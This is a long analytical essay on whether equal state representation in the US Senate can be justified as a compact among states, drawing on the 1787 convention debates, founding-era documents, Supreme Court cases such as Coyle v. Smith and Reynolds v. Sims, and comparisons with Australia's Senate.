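Johnson thought the delegates were arguing from different premises, since one side saw the states as districts of a single society and the other saw them as separate societies. In Madison's version of the speech, he argued that the states did exist as political societies and had interests as societies. If they were to go on existing, they needed some power to defend themselves, so he proposed to combine the two principles by representing the people in one chamber and the states in the other.

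An interest "of its own" could mean an interest that the state has even if no member shares it, such as an interest in continuing to exist. Nathaniel Gorham of Massachusetts, who spoke next, gave several reasons to doubt that such interests exist. Massachusetts had absorbed Plymouth, and Connecticut had absorbed New Haven. Gorham said that people on both sides had dreaded these unions, but everyone ended up safe and satisfied, and the old distinctions were forgotten. Plymouth had been a political society, but if its disappearance was a wrong, it is hard to say who was wronged once its former members and their descendants had stopped minding. They may still have lost something at the time, but that would have been a loss to persons, as premise 3 requires.

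Johnson's self-defence argument has a second weakness: it supports giving states seats but doesn't show that each state should have the same number. On June 25 the convention had agreed, by nine states to two, that state legislatures would choose the senators. Mason, from the largest state, favoured this because it would allow the state governments to defend themselves. On July 14 Charles Pinckney of South Carolina proposed a Senate of 36 members, ranging from one each for Delaware and Rhode Island to five for Virginia. This would also have represented states as states, but unequally, and the motion failed by six states to four. Sherman insisted the same day that the equal vote was needed more to protect state governments in general than to protect the small states. Wilson asked in reply whether the large states were less attached to their own existence than the small ones, or "more likely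 to commit suicide", and nobody seems to have answered him.

A modern defender can appeal to people's interest in governing themselves together with their neighbours, which no one can satisfy alone, rather than to imaginary beings. In *How Much of a Problem is the Senate?* (2018), the legal scholar Michael Dorf calls federalism a hedge and says that living in a liberal town in a liberal state softens the effect on him of national policies he dislikes. Harsanyi (2026), in *In defense of the Senate*, says that American democracy was never meant to let New Yorkers dictate Idaho's abortion laws or Texans impose their gun laws on Massachusetts. On this view, Idaho matters because of what its self-government does for the people who live there.

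This is a better argument than Johnson's, and it is compatible with premise 3, since the interest belongs to persons even though they can only satisfy it together. But it does not justify equal votes. Pennsylvanians have the same interest in Pennsylvania's self-government as Delawareans have in Delaware's, and in Hamilton's example there are ten times as many Pennsylvanians. The interest is also mainly in keeping certain decisions local. Primus (2018), in *More on the Unprincipled Nature of the Senate*, argues that apportioning the Senate by population would leave the structure of federalism unchanged. States would still elect their own governments and make most policy on schools, crime and land use. Idaho's control over its abortion laws depends on whether Congress may legislate on abortion. If it may, the Senate can vote to override those laws even though Idaho has two seats.

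### Equal seats without a compact

Even if all the premises are true, one people might still decide to give its regions equal seats in one chamber. Premise 2 would then be a presumption, which good enough reasons could outweigh. Dorf (2018) points out in *A Tentative Burkean Defense of Something Like the Senate* that democracies already accept courts and central banks that no majority controls. Scholars disagree about how good the reasons must be. Legomsky would allow departures from majority rule only where needed to protect popular sovereignty, political equality, fundamental rights or the basic institutions of government, while Dorf and Primus would consider a wider range of reasons.

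If a people sets up an equal chamber for its benefits, rather than because the founding units are owed one, it may abolish the chamber without wronging any unit if the benefits fail to appear. The benefits also limit how unequal in population the units can reasonably be. Nolan (2026), in *Yes Obviously the Senate Should Be Abolished*, imagines a country made up of a city of ten million and a desert with one hermit, each with the same number of representatives. No practical purpose would justify that arrangement, but a compact theorist would have to say that the hermit is entitled to half the representatives if those were the terms of entry.

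These practical defences have been in the news since July 2026, when the Democratic Socialists of America published a platform calling for the Senate's abolition (Rowe, 2026, *What would happen if the DSA abolished the Senate?*). Harsanyi replied that the Senate restrains thin majorities in a divided country. He quoted *Federalist* No. 62, in which Madison called it an advantage that every law would need a majority of the people and then of the states.

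Any second chamber with different members and longer terms would slow lawmaking, however its seats were distributed. Feldman recounts that Madison originally planned for state legislatures to elect senators of high repute, who would temper the House, and for seats to follow population. Harsanyi also says that the filibuster, a Senate rule that lets 41 of the 100 senators keep most bills from a vote, is now the only constraint on senators' worst impulses. The filibuster would slow lawmaking equally in a chamber elected from districts of equal population. A chamber that gives each state equal weight can also do more than obstruct. Madison warned on July 14 that the Senate could use the powers it did not share with the House to impose measures on the majority. It confirms federal judges without the House, for example, and Legomsky calculates that from 2015 to 2021 the party controlling the Senate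 represented states with between 44.8 and 46.9 per cent of the population.

Another defence of equal seats is that they hold the country together. Natelson (2021), in *Defending the Constitution*, argues that the framers balanced impartiality towards persons against impartiality towards states so that every region would feel fairly treated. He cites more than two centuries of union as evidence, and attributes the Civil War to one region's belief that it was being treated unfairly. But the southern states had equal seats in the Senate when they seceded, so the rule failed when it was most needed. Feldman agrees that the constitution has held the country together, but adds that survival does not show the arrangement is just or even wise.

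Dorf offers the most careful current defence, arguing that extra weight protects small regions. He notes that other federations also give small members extra weight. Ontario, Quebec and the Maritime provinces as a group have equal numbers of Canadian senators, though Ontario has about seven times as many people as the Maritimes. In Germany's Bundesrat, the largest state has 13 times as many people per vote as the smallest, and in Australia's Senate the ratio is over 15 to 1. Dorf doubts that the designers of all these systems were blindly following custom. A plausible reason is that extra seats stop the interests of large states from dominating those of small ones, and he would put the burden of proof on those who want to remove them. Ellsworth had given an example of such domination on June 30, 1787, when he said that if a commercial treaty allowed only three or four free ports, delegates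 from the large states might combine to choose Boston, Philadelphia and somewhere on the Chesapeake.

Dorf defends only giving small states some extra representation. He concedes that nothing justifies ratios as large as the American ones, so even if his argument succeeds, it does not support the Senate as it stands.

Primus replies that small states do not have shared interests. Vermont and Wyoming have different interests, as Georgia and Delaware did in 1787, and Hawaii and Rhode Island are more urban than the country as a whole. The small states do share an interest in keeping their extra power, but so does every group with extra power. Primus imagines a Senate with two members for each initial letter of voters' surnames. People whose names begin with Q or X could defend themselves very effectively against people whose names begin with M or S, but that would be no reason to adopt the system.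 He accepts that a Senate apportioned by population would move power from rural to urban voters. But rural voters live in large states too, and he sees no reason to give them special protection that poor or young voters do not get. In a Senate apportioned by population, Wyoming's 600,000 people would have about as much influence as any other 600,000, such as those in the Rio Grande Valley.

American state legislatures provide some evidence on whether cities disregard rural interests when seats follow population. Since *Reynolds v. Sims* in 1964, states have had to draw districts of equal population in both chambers, and critics predicted at the time that Chicago would dominate Illinois. Buchanan, in *The End of the Two-Senators-per-State Rule*, says that after half a century no one has made a systematic case that legislatures ignore rural areas. This is suggestive, but Buchanan relies mostly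 on his own impressions of states such as Massachusetts and California, and the lack of such a case is weaker evidence than a study that looked for the harm and did not find it.

Primus leaves open the possibility that regional protection could justify extra seats, and Dorf's foreign examples suggest where it might. A union could contain a minority with its own language or religion that would lose vote after vote without extra seats. Equal seats for each unit would help that minority only if it lived in small units. Most of Canada's French speakers live in Quebec, the second most populous of ten provinces. If every province had the same number of senators, Quebec would hold a tenth of the provincial seats, less than half the share its population would give it.

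## Whether the American states were independent before the union

The status version of the compact argument depends on the founding units having been independent before they united. On June 19, 1787, delegates at Philadelphia debated whether the American states had been. Luther Martin claimed that separation from Britain had put the states in a state of nature towards each other. According to Madison's notes, he added that they would still be in it if they had not formed the Confederation.

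James Wilson replied by reading from the Declaration of Independence, in which Congress declared the "United Colonies" to be free and independent states. He inferred that they had become independent "not Individually but Unitedly". Alexander Hamilton agreed and denied that the states had ever been in a state of nature. Both sides accepted that the states were independent of Britain but disagreed about whether they had ever been independent of one another.

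Rufus King of Massachusetts argued that the American states lacked the powers of sovereigns because they could not make war, peace, alliances or treaties. He called them "dumb" because they could not speak to a foreign sovereign, and deaf because they could not hear one. Congress, by contrast, could declare a lawful war even against the states' instructions. King concluded that the states had formed a confederacy in some respects and a nation in others.

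But King was describing the states in 1787, while Martin's claim was about 1776. Under the Articles of Confederation, the states had given Congress the sole right to decide on war and peace. King himself said that they had "divested themselves" of essential parts of their sovereignty, which implies that they once had those parts. His speech is good evidence that the states were less than sovereign when the convention met, but it supports Martin's claim about how they began.

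In June 1776, Wilson was among the delegates who thought it too early to declare independence. *The International Law Origins of American Federalism* (Bellia and Clark, 2020) quotes Thomas Jefferson's account of these delegates' argument. They argued that if a colony's delegates had no authority to declare it independent, the other colonies could not do so for it, "the colonies being as yet perfectly independent of each other". Jefferson was summarising several speakers, so Wilson may never have used those words, and "as yet" allows that the colonies' relationship could change once Congress acted. Still, the argument makes each colony's consent necessary, which is hard to reconcile with Wilson's later view that the colonies became independent only as a body.

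### What the documents show

Both men could find support in the Declaration. The law professors Bellia and Clark rely on the word "state". In the law of nations, the rules that writers such as Vattel set out for relations between countries, a state was a sovereign nation. Congress used the word in that sense when it dissolved the colonies' connection with "the State of Great Britain". In the same sentence it claimed for the new states the powers to levy war, conclude peace, contract alliances and establish commerce. In *Ware v. Hylton*, a Supreme Court case of 1796, Justice Samuel Chase read the Declaration to mean that each colony had become a sovereign state, and that the colonies had not declared independence "jointly".

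But Congress issued a single declaration for all thirteen colonies, and the steps leading to it suggest that none expected to become a state alone. The legal historian Craig Green describes these steps in *United/States* (2020). In April 1776 North Carolina authorised its delegates to "concur" with those of the other colonies in declaring independence. On May 10 Congress recommended that the colonies set up new governments. Five days later Virginia's convention told its delegates to propose that Congress declare the colonies "free and independent States", so even the largest and strongest colony left the announcement to Congress.

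These instructions also give Martin's case a little support. North Carolina and Virginia both reserved the right to form their own governments, and a community that sends delegates with instructions acts like a principal with an agent. The colonies were plainly distinct communities before July 1776, but it is harder to show that they were sovereign, because they were British colonies until then and members of a union already at war afterwards.

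In Green's account, Delaware had not been a separate colony but the "Lower Counties" of Pennsylvania, with its own assembly but no charter or governor of its own. In June 1776 its legislature suspended royal authority, which cut its ties to both Britain and Pennsylvania, and in September a convention named it "the Delaware State". The other states treated it as their equal from the start. Green concludes that statehood was a new legal status that the states and Congress created together, not one inherited from the British colonies.

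Martin's best evidence is Article II of the Articles of Confederation, which says that "Each State retains its Sovereignty, freedom, and independence", along with every power it had not expressly delegated to Congress. Because a state can retain only what it already has, the wording implies that the states were already sovereign. Bellia and Clark think that this settled any doubt the Declaration had left. Article II settles less about 1776 than they suggest, because Congress approved the wording in November 1777 and it took effect in 1781. A later agreement can show what the parties believed about their past and fix their legal position from then on, but it cannot change what happened in 1776. The historian Jack Rakove, whom Bellia and Clark cite as an opponent, doubts that the drafters gave much thought to where sovereignty lay.

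The Articles of Confederation needed every state's approval, and Maryland withheld approval until 1781. Virginia claimed land west to the Pacific under a royal charter, and Maryland's leaders feared that it would sell this land, use the money to keep taxes low, and draw away Maryland's best families. Virginia eventually agreed to cede territory. Bellia and Clark argue that the need for each state's approval shows that each state was sovereign. Green replies that Maryland could block the Articles only because Congress had decided to require unanimity.

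Maryland's refusal to ratify the Articles had two effects, and each theory explains one of them. Maryland was not bound by the Articles, as one would expect if it was independent. The other twelve states could not bring the Articles into force among themselves either, which Maryland's independence doesn't explain, since twelve sovereigns can make a treaty without a thirteenth. They waited because they had accepted a common rule about how to form their confederation.

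In the first article of the 1783 peace treaty, the British king recognised the United States, listed one by one, as "free sovereign and independent States". Martin's side can point to the list and the plural. Wilson's side can reply that Congress appointed the negotiators, that one treaty covered all thirteen states, and that its second article drew a single outer boundary around the whole country. But the Articles had by then given Congress sole power over treaties, so a joint treaty is to be expected on either view. The treaty proves that Britain gave up its claims, but the king had no reason to care how the states were related to each other.

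The ratification of the Constitution is the strongest evidence that the states were separate peoples. North Carolina did not ratify until November 1789 and Rhode Island until 1790, so both were outside the new government when George Washington became president in April 1789. John Marshall later wrote that the American people had naturally met in their states, "and where else should they have assembled?" This treats the state conventions much like polling stations in a national vote. But Rhode Island was not bound by the other states' ratification, as a district that votes no in a national referendum would be by the overall result.

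The ratifications show that each state's people could refuse the new union in 1788, but not that the states were sovereign in 1776. This may be enough to defend the Senate, since the relevant union is the one that created it. The compact theorist needs only communities that were free to stay out, not Martin's state of nature.

### Webster, Calhoun and Lincoln

In January 1830 Daniel Webster answered Senator Robert Hayne of South Carolina, who had defended nullification. Webster argued that the Constitution was not a compact between states, because the people of the United States had established it "in the aggregate". But he accepted that the Confederation had been "in strictness, a compact" with the states as parties. Like Marshall, he held that Americans became a single people with the Constitution, so he could concede almost everything Martin had said about the years before it.

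John C. Calhoun's argument for nullification depended on the states remaining sovereign after ratification. He called the right to judge whether the federal government had exceeded its powers "an essential attribute of sovereignty" and held that the states had retained it. Independence in 1776 could not establish this, because a state might have given up the right in 1788. The ratification record is also evidence against his claim. As Green recounts, twenty-one opponents of the Constitution at Pennsylvania's convention asked for an amendment to restore the wording of Article II, including the states' "sovereignty, freedom and independency". The Tenth Amendment, which followed in 1791, reserves undelegated powers to the states or the people, but it omits both the word "sovereignty" and the requirement that delegations be express.

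The Senate twice voted for the compact account of the founding. *U.S. Term Limits, Inc. v. Thornton* (Walton, 2015), a student article that defends that account, cites resolutions of 1838 and 1860. In 1860, senators affirmed that the states had adopted the Constitution "severally as free and independent sovereignties". Calhoun had introduced the first set of resolutions and Jefferson Davis, soon to be president of the Confederacy, the second. Both men were trying to protect slavery, so the votes are evidence of what many senators found politically useful to believe.

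Andrew Jackson went to the other extreme in his proclamation against nullification, claiming that Americans "had no separate character" even under royal government. This is wrong, since Britain had governed Virginia and Massachusetts as separate colonies for well over a century.

Abraham Lincoln made a more careful version of the claim in his message to Congress of July 4, 1861, after eleven states had declared their secession. He argued that some dependent colonies had made the Union, and that the Union had then ended their dependence and made them states. The states therefore had no pre-Union sovereignty to return to.

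The events of 1776 fit Lincoln's account fairly well, since no colony had declared itself a state on its own. But if colonies made the Union, as his account also holds, then the original members were political communities that took part in founding it, even though they were not sovereign at the time. Lincoln had a good reply to the argument for secession, which depended on the states having a sovereignty they could resume. He had almost no answer to the claim that separate communities founded the Union, because his own account includes it.

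In *Texas v. White* (1869), Texas sued in the Supreme Court to recover federal bonds that its government had sold during the Civil War. Only a state could bring the case there, so the justices had to decide whether Texas had ever left the union. They held that it had not, because its admission had been "something more than a compact" and was final. Green nonetheless lists the case among sixteen in which the Court relied on a history in which the states came before the union. The justices could accept that history and still reject secession, because a sovereign can join a union that it has no right to leave.

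### Term limits in Arkansas

In November 1992 Arkansas voters amended their state constitution to limit how long politicians could serve. Amendment 73 barred anyone who had won three terms in the federal House or two in the Senate from appearing on the ballot for that chamber, though voters could still write in the name. The measure won nearly 60 per cent of the vote and carried every congressional district. Bobbie Hill, an Arkansas voter, sued on behalf of herself, other residents and the League of Women Voters of Arkansas. In *U.S. Term Limits, Inc. v. Thornton* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the congressional limits by five votes to four.

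The Constitution sets age, citizenship and residency requirements for members of Congress but has no express rule on whether states may add others. Arkansas argued that the Tenth Amendment reserved that power to the states. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, answered that states can reserve only powers they already had, and that no state had power over Congress before the Constitution created it. He added that even if the states had once had such a power, the framers meant the list of qualifications to be complete.

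Stevens added that the framers had rejected the idea of the nation as a collection of states, and that members of Congress owe their primary allegiance to the people of the nation. He concluded from this that when a state legislature sets the times, places and manner of a congressional election, it uses a power that the Constitution delegates to it, and that Congress may override its rules.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, who joined the majority, argued in a concurrence that Americans form a single national people. He wrote that the framers had "split the atom of sovereignty" and given each citizen two political capacities, one state and one federal. In his view, the federal government owed its existence and legitimacy to an act of the whole people, and a state could not interfere in the relationship between that people and its representatives.

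Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent cited evidence that the Constitution rests on the consent of each state's people. North Carolina was not bound until it ratified. The convention's draft preamble had named the people of each state, from New Hampshire to Georgia, and scholars have suggested that the drafters removed the names because they could not be sure who would ratify. Amendments need the approval of states, and even the president is chosen through state delegations of electors. Thomas found no procedure in the Constitution by which the undivided people of the nation could act. He concluded that where the Constitution did not address a power, that power stayed with each state or its people. He also disputed Stevens's reading of the word "reserved", since a room, for example, can be reserved for a group that has never used it before.

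Kennedy and Thomas both quoted a passage from *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) in which Marshall wrote that no "political dreamer" had ever thought of merging Americans into "one common mass". Kennedy took Marshall to mean that one people had acted in several places, while Thomas took him to mean that there were several peoples. Walton sides with Thomas but concedes that Marshall probably thought one people had formed the Constitution. He relies on an opinion Marshall wrote about two and a half weeks earlier, which contrasted "the people of America" with "the people of the several States".

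The Court could have reached either result under either theory. Nagel points out in *The Term Limits Dissent* that the peoples of the separate states could have agreed to give up the power to set qualifications, and that a single national people could have left that power to the states. Stevens's second answer shows this most clearly, because a list of qualifications meant to be complete would be complete whoever adopted it. His first answer also works without a national people, because separate peoples would have had no more power over a future Congress than a single people had. Thomas's rule about silence could likewise have come from a national people that wanted to keep its central government small.

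The theories may still have affected how much each justice was willing to read into a silent text. A reader who assumes the states began as separate peoples will look for a sign that they gave a power away, while one who assumes a single people will look for a sign that it left the power with the states. Stevens did not dispute the dissenters' history of the years before 1787, and he quoted an earlier opinion in which the Court had compared the states under the Articles to "independent nations bound together only by treaties".

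### What historians and lawyers now think

According to Green, most people who have considered the question believe that the states came first. He rejects both that view and Lincoln's, arguing that the states and the United States came into being together and depended on each other for legal recognition. He traces the popular view to the ratification debates of 1787 and 1788, when opponents of the Constitution exaggerated the states' earlier sovereignty because they wanted to save it, and supporters did so because they blamed it for the Confederation's failures. Green has since extended the argument in *Beyond States*, whose abstract, reproduced by the Legal History Blog (2023), describes statehood as especially malleable at the founding, in the Civil War and during Reconstruction.

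His evidence is strong against the idea that thirteen fully formed countries met to sign a treaty, but weaker against the claim that the states were separate sovereigns, because a state can depend on others and still be sovereign. Wartime allies may owe their survival to one another and remain separate countries, and new countries often seek recognition from their neighbours. Gordon Wood, a leading historian of the period, still describes the Confederation as a treaty among thirteen sovereign states and compares it to the European Union.

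Bellia and Clark offer the fullest recent legal case for Wood's side. They argue that if "states" meant sovereign nations in 1776, it meant the same in the Constitution, and that under the law of nations a sovereign kept every right it had not clearly and expressly surrendered. They build on *Franchise Tax Board v. Hyatt* (2019), in which the Supreme Court overruled a forty-year-old precedent and held that one state cannot be sued in another's courts without its consent. Justice Thomas, this time writing for the majority, said that after independence the states "considered themselves fully sovereign nations".

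Their argument relies heavily on the word "state", which Rakove thinks had several overlapping meanings at the time. The legal historian Martin Flaherty has responded to the article, and the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Federalism, Originalism, and Constitutional History* describes his subject as how such bold originalist work uses history and how professional historians regard it. Originalists hold that judges should apply the Constitution's meaning at the time of its adoption. In *Against Constitutional Originalism*, Jonathan Gienapp argues more broadly that originalists have never truly reckoned with the history of the founding and that their method is at odds with how the founders understood constitutions.

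Gienapp (2023) also reopens the case for early nationalism in *Representing the Nation*, a study of Gouverneur Morris, a Pennsylvania delegate to the convention. Gienapp begins by observing that few truisms have lasted as well as the belief that there was little nationalism at the founding. Morris told the other delegates that the states had originally been "nothing more than colonial corporations", and asked what it would matter to America's happiness if all their charters and constitutions were thrown into the fire. Few delegates agreed with him, but his speeches show that a prominent framer could deny the states' sovereignty outright in 1787, which suggests that not everyone regarded it as settled.

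Gregory Ablavsky questions the assumption, shared by both theories, that either the states or the nation held sovereignty in 1776. In *Empire States* (2019), he describes a shift in the late eighteenth century from many bodies holding some authority to Americans recognising only two legitimate sovereigns, the states and the union. If he is right, these categories were still taking shape in 1776.

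### What 1776 settles about representation

If Martin was right, New Jersey was free in 1776 to refuse a union with Virginia. That freedom would not by itself entitle it to an equal vote once it joined, since sovereigns can accept less. When Congress debated the Articles that year, John Witherspoon of New Jersey argued that the colonies were individuals making a bargain, and so had a right to vote as individuals. According to the record that Bellia and Clark quote, John Adams replied that the colonies' present status was beside the point, and that the delegates had to decide what the bargain should make of them. Adams could therefore oppose equal votes without disputing Witherspoon's account of that status.

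If Wilson was right, the status version of the compact argument fails, because the states had no earlier sovereignty that could entitle them to an equal vote. The promise and bargain versions survive, since a promise can bind whether or not the person who receives it is sovereign. Even if Wilson was right, it would not follow that seats should be allotted by population. In the same debate he objected that ten thousand men should not gain the same right as forty thousand merely by being called a "State". That objection concerns how the forty thousand are treated, so it would be just as strong if the ten thousand had once been a sovereign nation.

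On Green's account, Delaware was a founding unit because it took part in making the union, but it brought no prior sovereignty to it. The history of the equal vote fits this account better than it fits Martin's theory. When the first Continental Congress met in 1774, Delaware, then known as the Lower Counties, voted on the same terms as Pennsylvania, to which it still legally belonged. Congress gave each delegation one vote, explaining in its resolution that it had no proper means of determining each colony's importance. Equal voting, which Martin derived from sovereignty, therefore began almost two years before any American claim to sovereignty.

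## Members admitted later and units that were never sovereign

Thirty-seven of the fifty states took no part in the agreement of 1787 and 1788. The thirteen founding states elect 26 of the 100 senators. They fell to half of the Senate when Congress admitted Michigan in 1837, and they have been a minority since Florida's admission in 1845. The later-admitted states include the most populous state, California, and the five least populous at the 2020 census: Wyoming, Vermont, Alaska, North Dakota and South Dakota. Delaware, the least populous founding state, ranks sixth from the bottom.

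The people who gain most from equal votes today live mostly in states that took no part in the bargaining at Philadelphia. A compact theorist has to explain why an agreement among thirteen communities entitles these later states to equal weight.

### Where the later states came from

| Origin | States | Senators |
|---|---|---|
| Founding states | 13 | 26 |
| Some earlier independence (Vermont, Texas, Hawaii) | 3 | 6 |
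| Separated from an existing state (Kentucky, Maine, West Virginia) | 3 | 6 |
| Made from territory under federal control | 31 | 62 |

Vermont declared its independence from New York in 1777 and ran its own affairs until 1791, according to the Constitution Annotated (2022), the official legal commentary prepared for Congress. Texas was a republic until the United States annexed it in 1845. Both had governed themselves outside any union, so they fit Luther Martin's picture of independent states better than New Jersey does. Hawaii is a weaker case because the United States annexed it in 1898 and governed it as a territory until 1959, so its people were not sovereign when they accepted statehood. Gary Lawson, in the Heritage Foundation's *The Admissions Clause* (2025), mistakenly groups Hawaii with Texas as never having been a federal territory.

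Virginia, Kentucky and West Virginia each have two senators. If Kentucky and West Virginia had inherited their standing from Virginia, a founding state, the three states would have divided Virginia's two senators among them.

Congress created the other thirty-one states. It governed most of them as territories first, chose their borders and decided when they were ready for statehood. In 1889 it divided Dakota Territory in two, which gave the same people four senators instead of two. Under the terms of its annexation, Texas may form up to four more states from its land, which would give that land ten senators instead of two, although Lawson leaves open whether Congress would have to approve each new state. If a state's equal vote reflects what kind of community it is, it is odd that a legislature can double the number of votes by dividing a territory.

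Even if everything Martin said about 1776 is true, the status version of the compact argument applies to at most sixteen states, which have 32 senators.

### Equal footing

The delegates at Philadelphia considered guaranteeing equality to new states and decided against it. According to the Quill Project's copy of Madison's notes, Elbridge Gerry said on July 14 that he favored admitting western states on liberal terms but not "putting ourselves into their hands". He proposed limiting their number so that they could never outnumber the Atlantic states. Roger Sherman replied that the new states probably never would, and that the delegates' own children and grandchildren might live there. The convention rejected the limit.

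In August a drafting committee proposed that new states join "on the same terms with the original States". Gouverneur Morris moved to strike those words because he feared the West would come to overwhelm the East. Madison objected that westerners neither would nor should submit to a union that ranked them below the other states. Morris won by nine states to two, with Maryland and Virginia opposed, as Pfander and Joffroy point out in *Equal Footing and the States "Now Existing"* (2021). The final text provides only that Congress "may" admit new states.

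When Congress admitted Tennessee in 1796, it declared the new state to be on an equal footing with the original ones "in all respects whatsoever", and it used similar words for later states. The Supreme Court turned this practice into a constitutional rule, the equal footing doctrine, under which a new state has the same powers of government as the original thirteen. In *Pollard's Lessee v. Hagan* (1845), it held that Alabama owned the land under its navigable waters because the original states owned theirs. Congress had tried to keep that land for the United States as a condition of Alabama's admission.

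The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Coyle v. Smith* (1911). In 1906 Congress set terms for Oklahoma's admission, including that the capital stay at Guthrie until 1913. Oklahoma's constitutional convention accepted the terms by an "ordinance irrevocable", which the voters ratified. In December 1910 the state legislature voted to move the capital to Oklahoma City, and property owners in Guthrie sued.

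Their lawyers made a compact argument, calling the terms of admission an agreement between "high contracting parties" and citing Vattel on the law of nations. They argued that every state had given up some sovereign powers on entering the union, and that Oklahoma had agreed to give up this one for a few years.

Justice Horace Lurton, writing for the majority, rejected this. Congress has the power to admit "States", he reasoned, and the powers of the original thirteen define what a state is. If Congress could make a new state give up some of those powers, the union would contain two classes of members. Congress can still refuse to admit a territory until the territory changes its laws, as Congress did when it required Utah to prohibit polygamy. It can also regulate subjects already within its power, such as Indian affairs and public land. But those regulations bind the state because Congress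 has authority over the subject, not because the state agreed to them. Two justices dissented without giving reasons.

The Court protected Oklahoma's equality by releasing it from a promise its voters had made about three years earlier. Lurton treated equality as a feature of the union that no member could give up by agreement. A compact theorist who relies on *Coyle* cannot also hold that states are bound by whatever terms of entry they accepted.

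*Coyle* concerns the powers of state governments, and a commentary from the National Constitution Center describes the doctrine's reach in the case law as relatively limited. Senate seats have a firmer basis because the Constitution gives two senators to "each State", and its consent clause protects later states as well as founders. Pfander and Joffroy accept that the rules on representation in Congress put the states on an equal footing, although the convention adopted no general guarantee.

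Wyoming would therefore keep its two senators even if Lurton was wrong about everything else. He may have been, since he read into the Constitution an equality that the delegates had voted to remove. Pfander and Joffroy trace part of the doctrine's growth to southerners who argued, when Missouri sought admission, that new states had the same right to permit slavery as old ones. Hills (2021), in *The Unwritten Constitution for Admitting States*, argues that the lasting rules on admission rest on conventions that both parties came to accept, not on the text or its original meaning. Lawson acknowledges such doubts but considers the doctrine settled law.

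### A standing offer

Defenders of compact theory can reply that the founders made an offer to future states, and that each new state accepted it. People often join agreements this way. Someone who buys into a partnership, for example, can have the same rights as the first partners if the contract provides for it.

There is good evidence of such an offer. In October 1780 Congress resolved that lands the states ceded to it would become new states with "the same rights of sovereignty, freedom and independence" as the others. In the Northwest Ordinance of July 1787, Congress provided for three to five states north-west of the Ohio River, each to enter on an equal footing once it had 60,000 inhabitants. Settlers moved there after Congress made that promise, so Ohio, Indiana, Illinois, Michigan and Wisconsin can reasonably claim to have accepted the offer.

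The claim is weaker for states further west, on land that other countries held in 1787. Lawson reports that both Morris and Levi Lincoln, Thomas Jefferson's attorney general, thought Congress could admit states only from territory the country had possessed in 1788. Jefferson wavered. If Morris and Lincoln were right, nobody had offered Wyoming anything. Lurton also described admission as a power that Congress exercises "with discretion", so a territory could not insist on statehood even if it met every condition.

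Most territories did not have the choice Rhode Island had in 1790, when it was free to stay out of the Union. Wyoming's settlers already lived under federal law, and refusing statehood would have left them in a territory with no vote in the Senate. They had good reason to accept, but they were not an independent community deciding whether to unite with others.

Existing members also had an interest in who joined. Delaware began with one thirteenth of the votes in the Senate and now has one fiftieth. Parties to an agreement would normally expect a say before others dilute their share, and under the Articles of Confederation nine states had to approve any newcomer except Canada. The committee's draft of the Constitution required approval by two-thirds of Congress. Morris, with Martin's support, persuaded the convention to remove that requirement, so a simple majority in each chamber is enough.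 Delaware's people agreed to this rule in advance when they ratified the Constitution.

The standing offer can therefore explain how Wyoming acquired a legal right to equal votes. But on this explanation, Wyoming has the right because the existing members extended it to all members, whether or not they were founders. A union founded by one people could have done the same.

### Equality as one of the terms

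A compact theorist can accept this and answer that the founders agreed on equality among members, whoever the members turned out to be. The words "each State" and "no State" support this reading, and so does the defeat of Gerry's limit. The nine-to-two vote against equal terms counts against it, but Morris's motion did not change the rule on senators. Admitting a state with only one senator would have violated that rule. The reply is therefore right about Senate seats as a reading of the Constitution, but doubtful about equality in general.

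The moral argument for equal weight is weaker for states admitted later. Wyoming, which was never sovereign, has as many Senate seats as New Jersey, so the rule does not depend on prior sovereignty. The bargain version of the argument does not explain the rule well either. Delaware held out for equality to protect itself, and every small state that joined later reduced Delaware's share. Wyoming had little to trade, because the union already governed its land and people.

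That leaves the promise version, in which Wyoming benefits from a promise that others made to one another. Such promises can be binding, as when a parent buys life insurance that names a child as beneficiary. But the first members' agreement does little to justify giving members of very different sizes equal votes. A defender would need to show that equal voting was a good rule to agree on, which leads back to the practical arguments about small regions and national unity.

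### Australia's Original States

The Australian Constitution guarantees equal representation in the Senate only to the founding states, the six British colonies that federated in 1901. Section 7 gives these "Original States" the same number of senators, with at least six each, and Parliament may change the number as long as they stay equal. Under section 121, Parliament may admit or establish new states on whatever terms it thinks fit, including "the extent of representation in either House".

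Australia's Original States are the six that belonged to the federation when it began. Earlier sovereignty is irrelevant, since all six had been British colonies. The constitution lists New Zealand among the colonies that could become states, but it stayed out. If New Zealand joined now, it would have to negotiate for its Senate seats, while Tasmania, with roughly a tenth of New Zealand's population, would keep its twelve. Australia has not admitted a new state since 1901, so nobody knows how many seats Parliament would grant one. Parliament has given two senators each to the Northern Territory and the Australian Capital Territory.

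An American version of this rule would guarantee equality among the thirteen founding states and let Congress decide how many senators each of the other thirty-seven should have. Equal weight would work this way if it were a right of founders. This arrangement would be hard to justify to anyone in a new state. A family that moved from Tasmania to a new state of the same size could lose most of its weight in the Senate just because its new home had joined later. Sherman's remark about the delegates' grandchildren applies here too, because people who move between old and new states do not become less entitled to representation by moving.

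### Counties in Alabama and Colorado

In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court had to explain why equal seats were acceptable for states in Congress but not for counties in a state legislature. The case arose in Alabama, where the legislature had ignored its duty to redistribute seats every ten years and still used the 1900 census. By 1960, Bullock County had two representatives for 13,462 people, while Houston County had one for 50,718. After voters in Jefferson County sued, the legislature proposed a constitutional amendment that would give each of the 67 counties one senator. The plan resembled the federal Senate, and lawyers called the comparison the federal analogy.

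Chief Justice Earl Warren, writing for the majority, held that both chambers of a state legislature must be apportioned by population. He wrote that "legislators represent people, not trees or acres" and that the weight of a citizen's vote could not depend on where the citizen lived. In 1787, James Wilson had used much the same reasoning against equal votes for states.

Warren wrote that the federal Senate came from a compromise in which "a group of formerly independent States bound themselves together under one national government". Counties, by contrast, had never been sovereign. States created them as convenient agencies and could change their powers at will. He added that the founders had not meant Congress to be a model for the states, since 36 states had begun with constitutions that based both chambers wholly or mainly on population.

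In *Lucas v. Forty-Fourth General Assembly of Colorado*, decided the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to a plan that voters had chosen. In November 1962 Coloradans voted 305,700 to 172,725 for a House based on population and a Senate that gave extra weight to thinly populated areas. Counties with 33.2 per cent of the people could elect most of that Senate. Voters rejected a rival plan to base both chambers on population, and a majority in every county preferred the plan that passed.

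Warren doubted that the voters had faced a clear choice, because the rival plan would have kept countywide elections for senators. Under the existing system, each Denver voter had to choose eight senators and 17 representatives. He also held that the referendum made no difference, because a majority cannot vote away an individual's right to an equally weighted vote. Justice Tom Clark, dissenting, observed that a much smaller share of Americans could elect a majority of the United States Senate.

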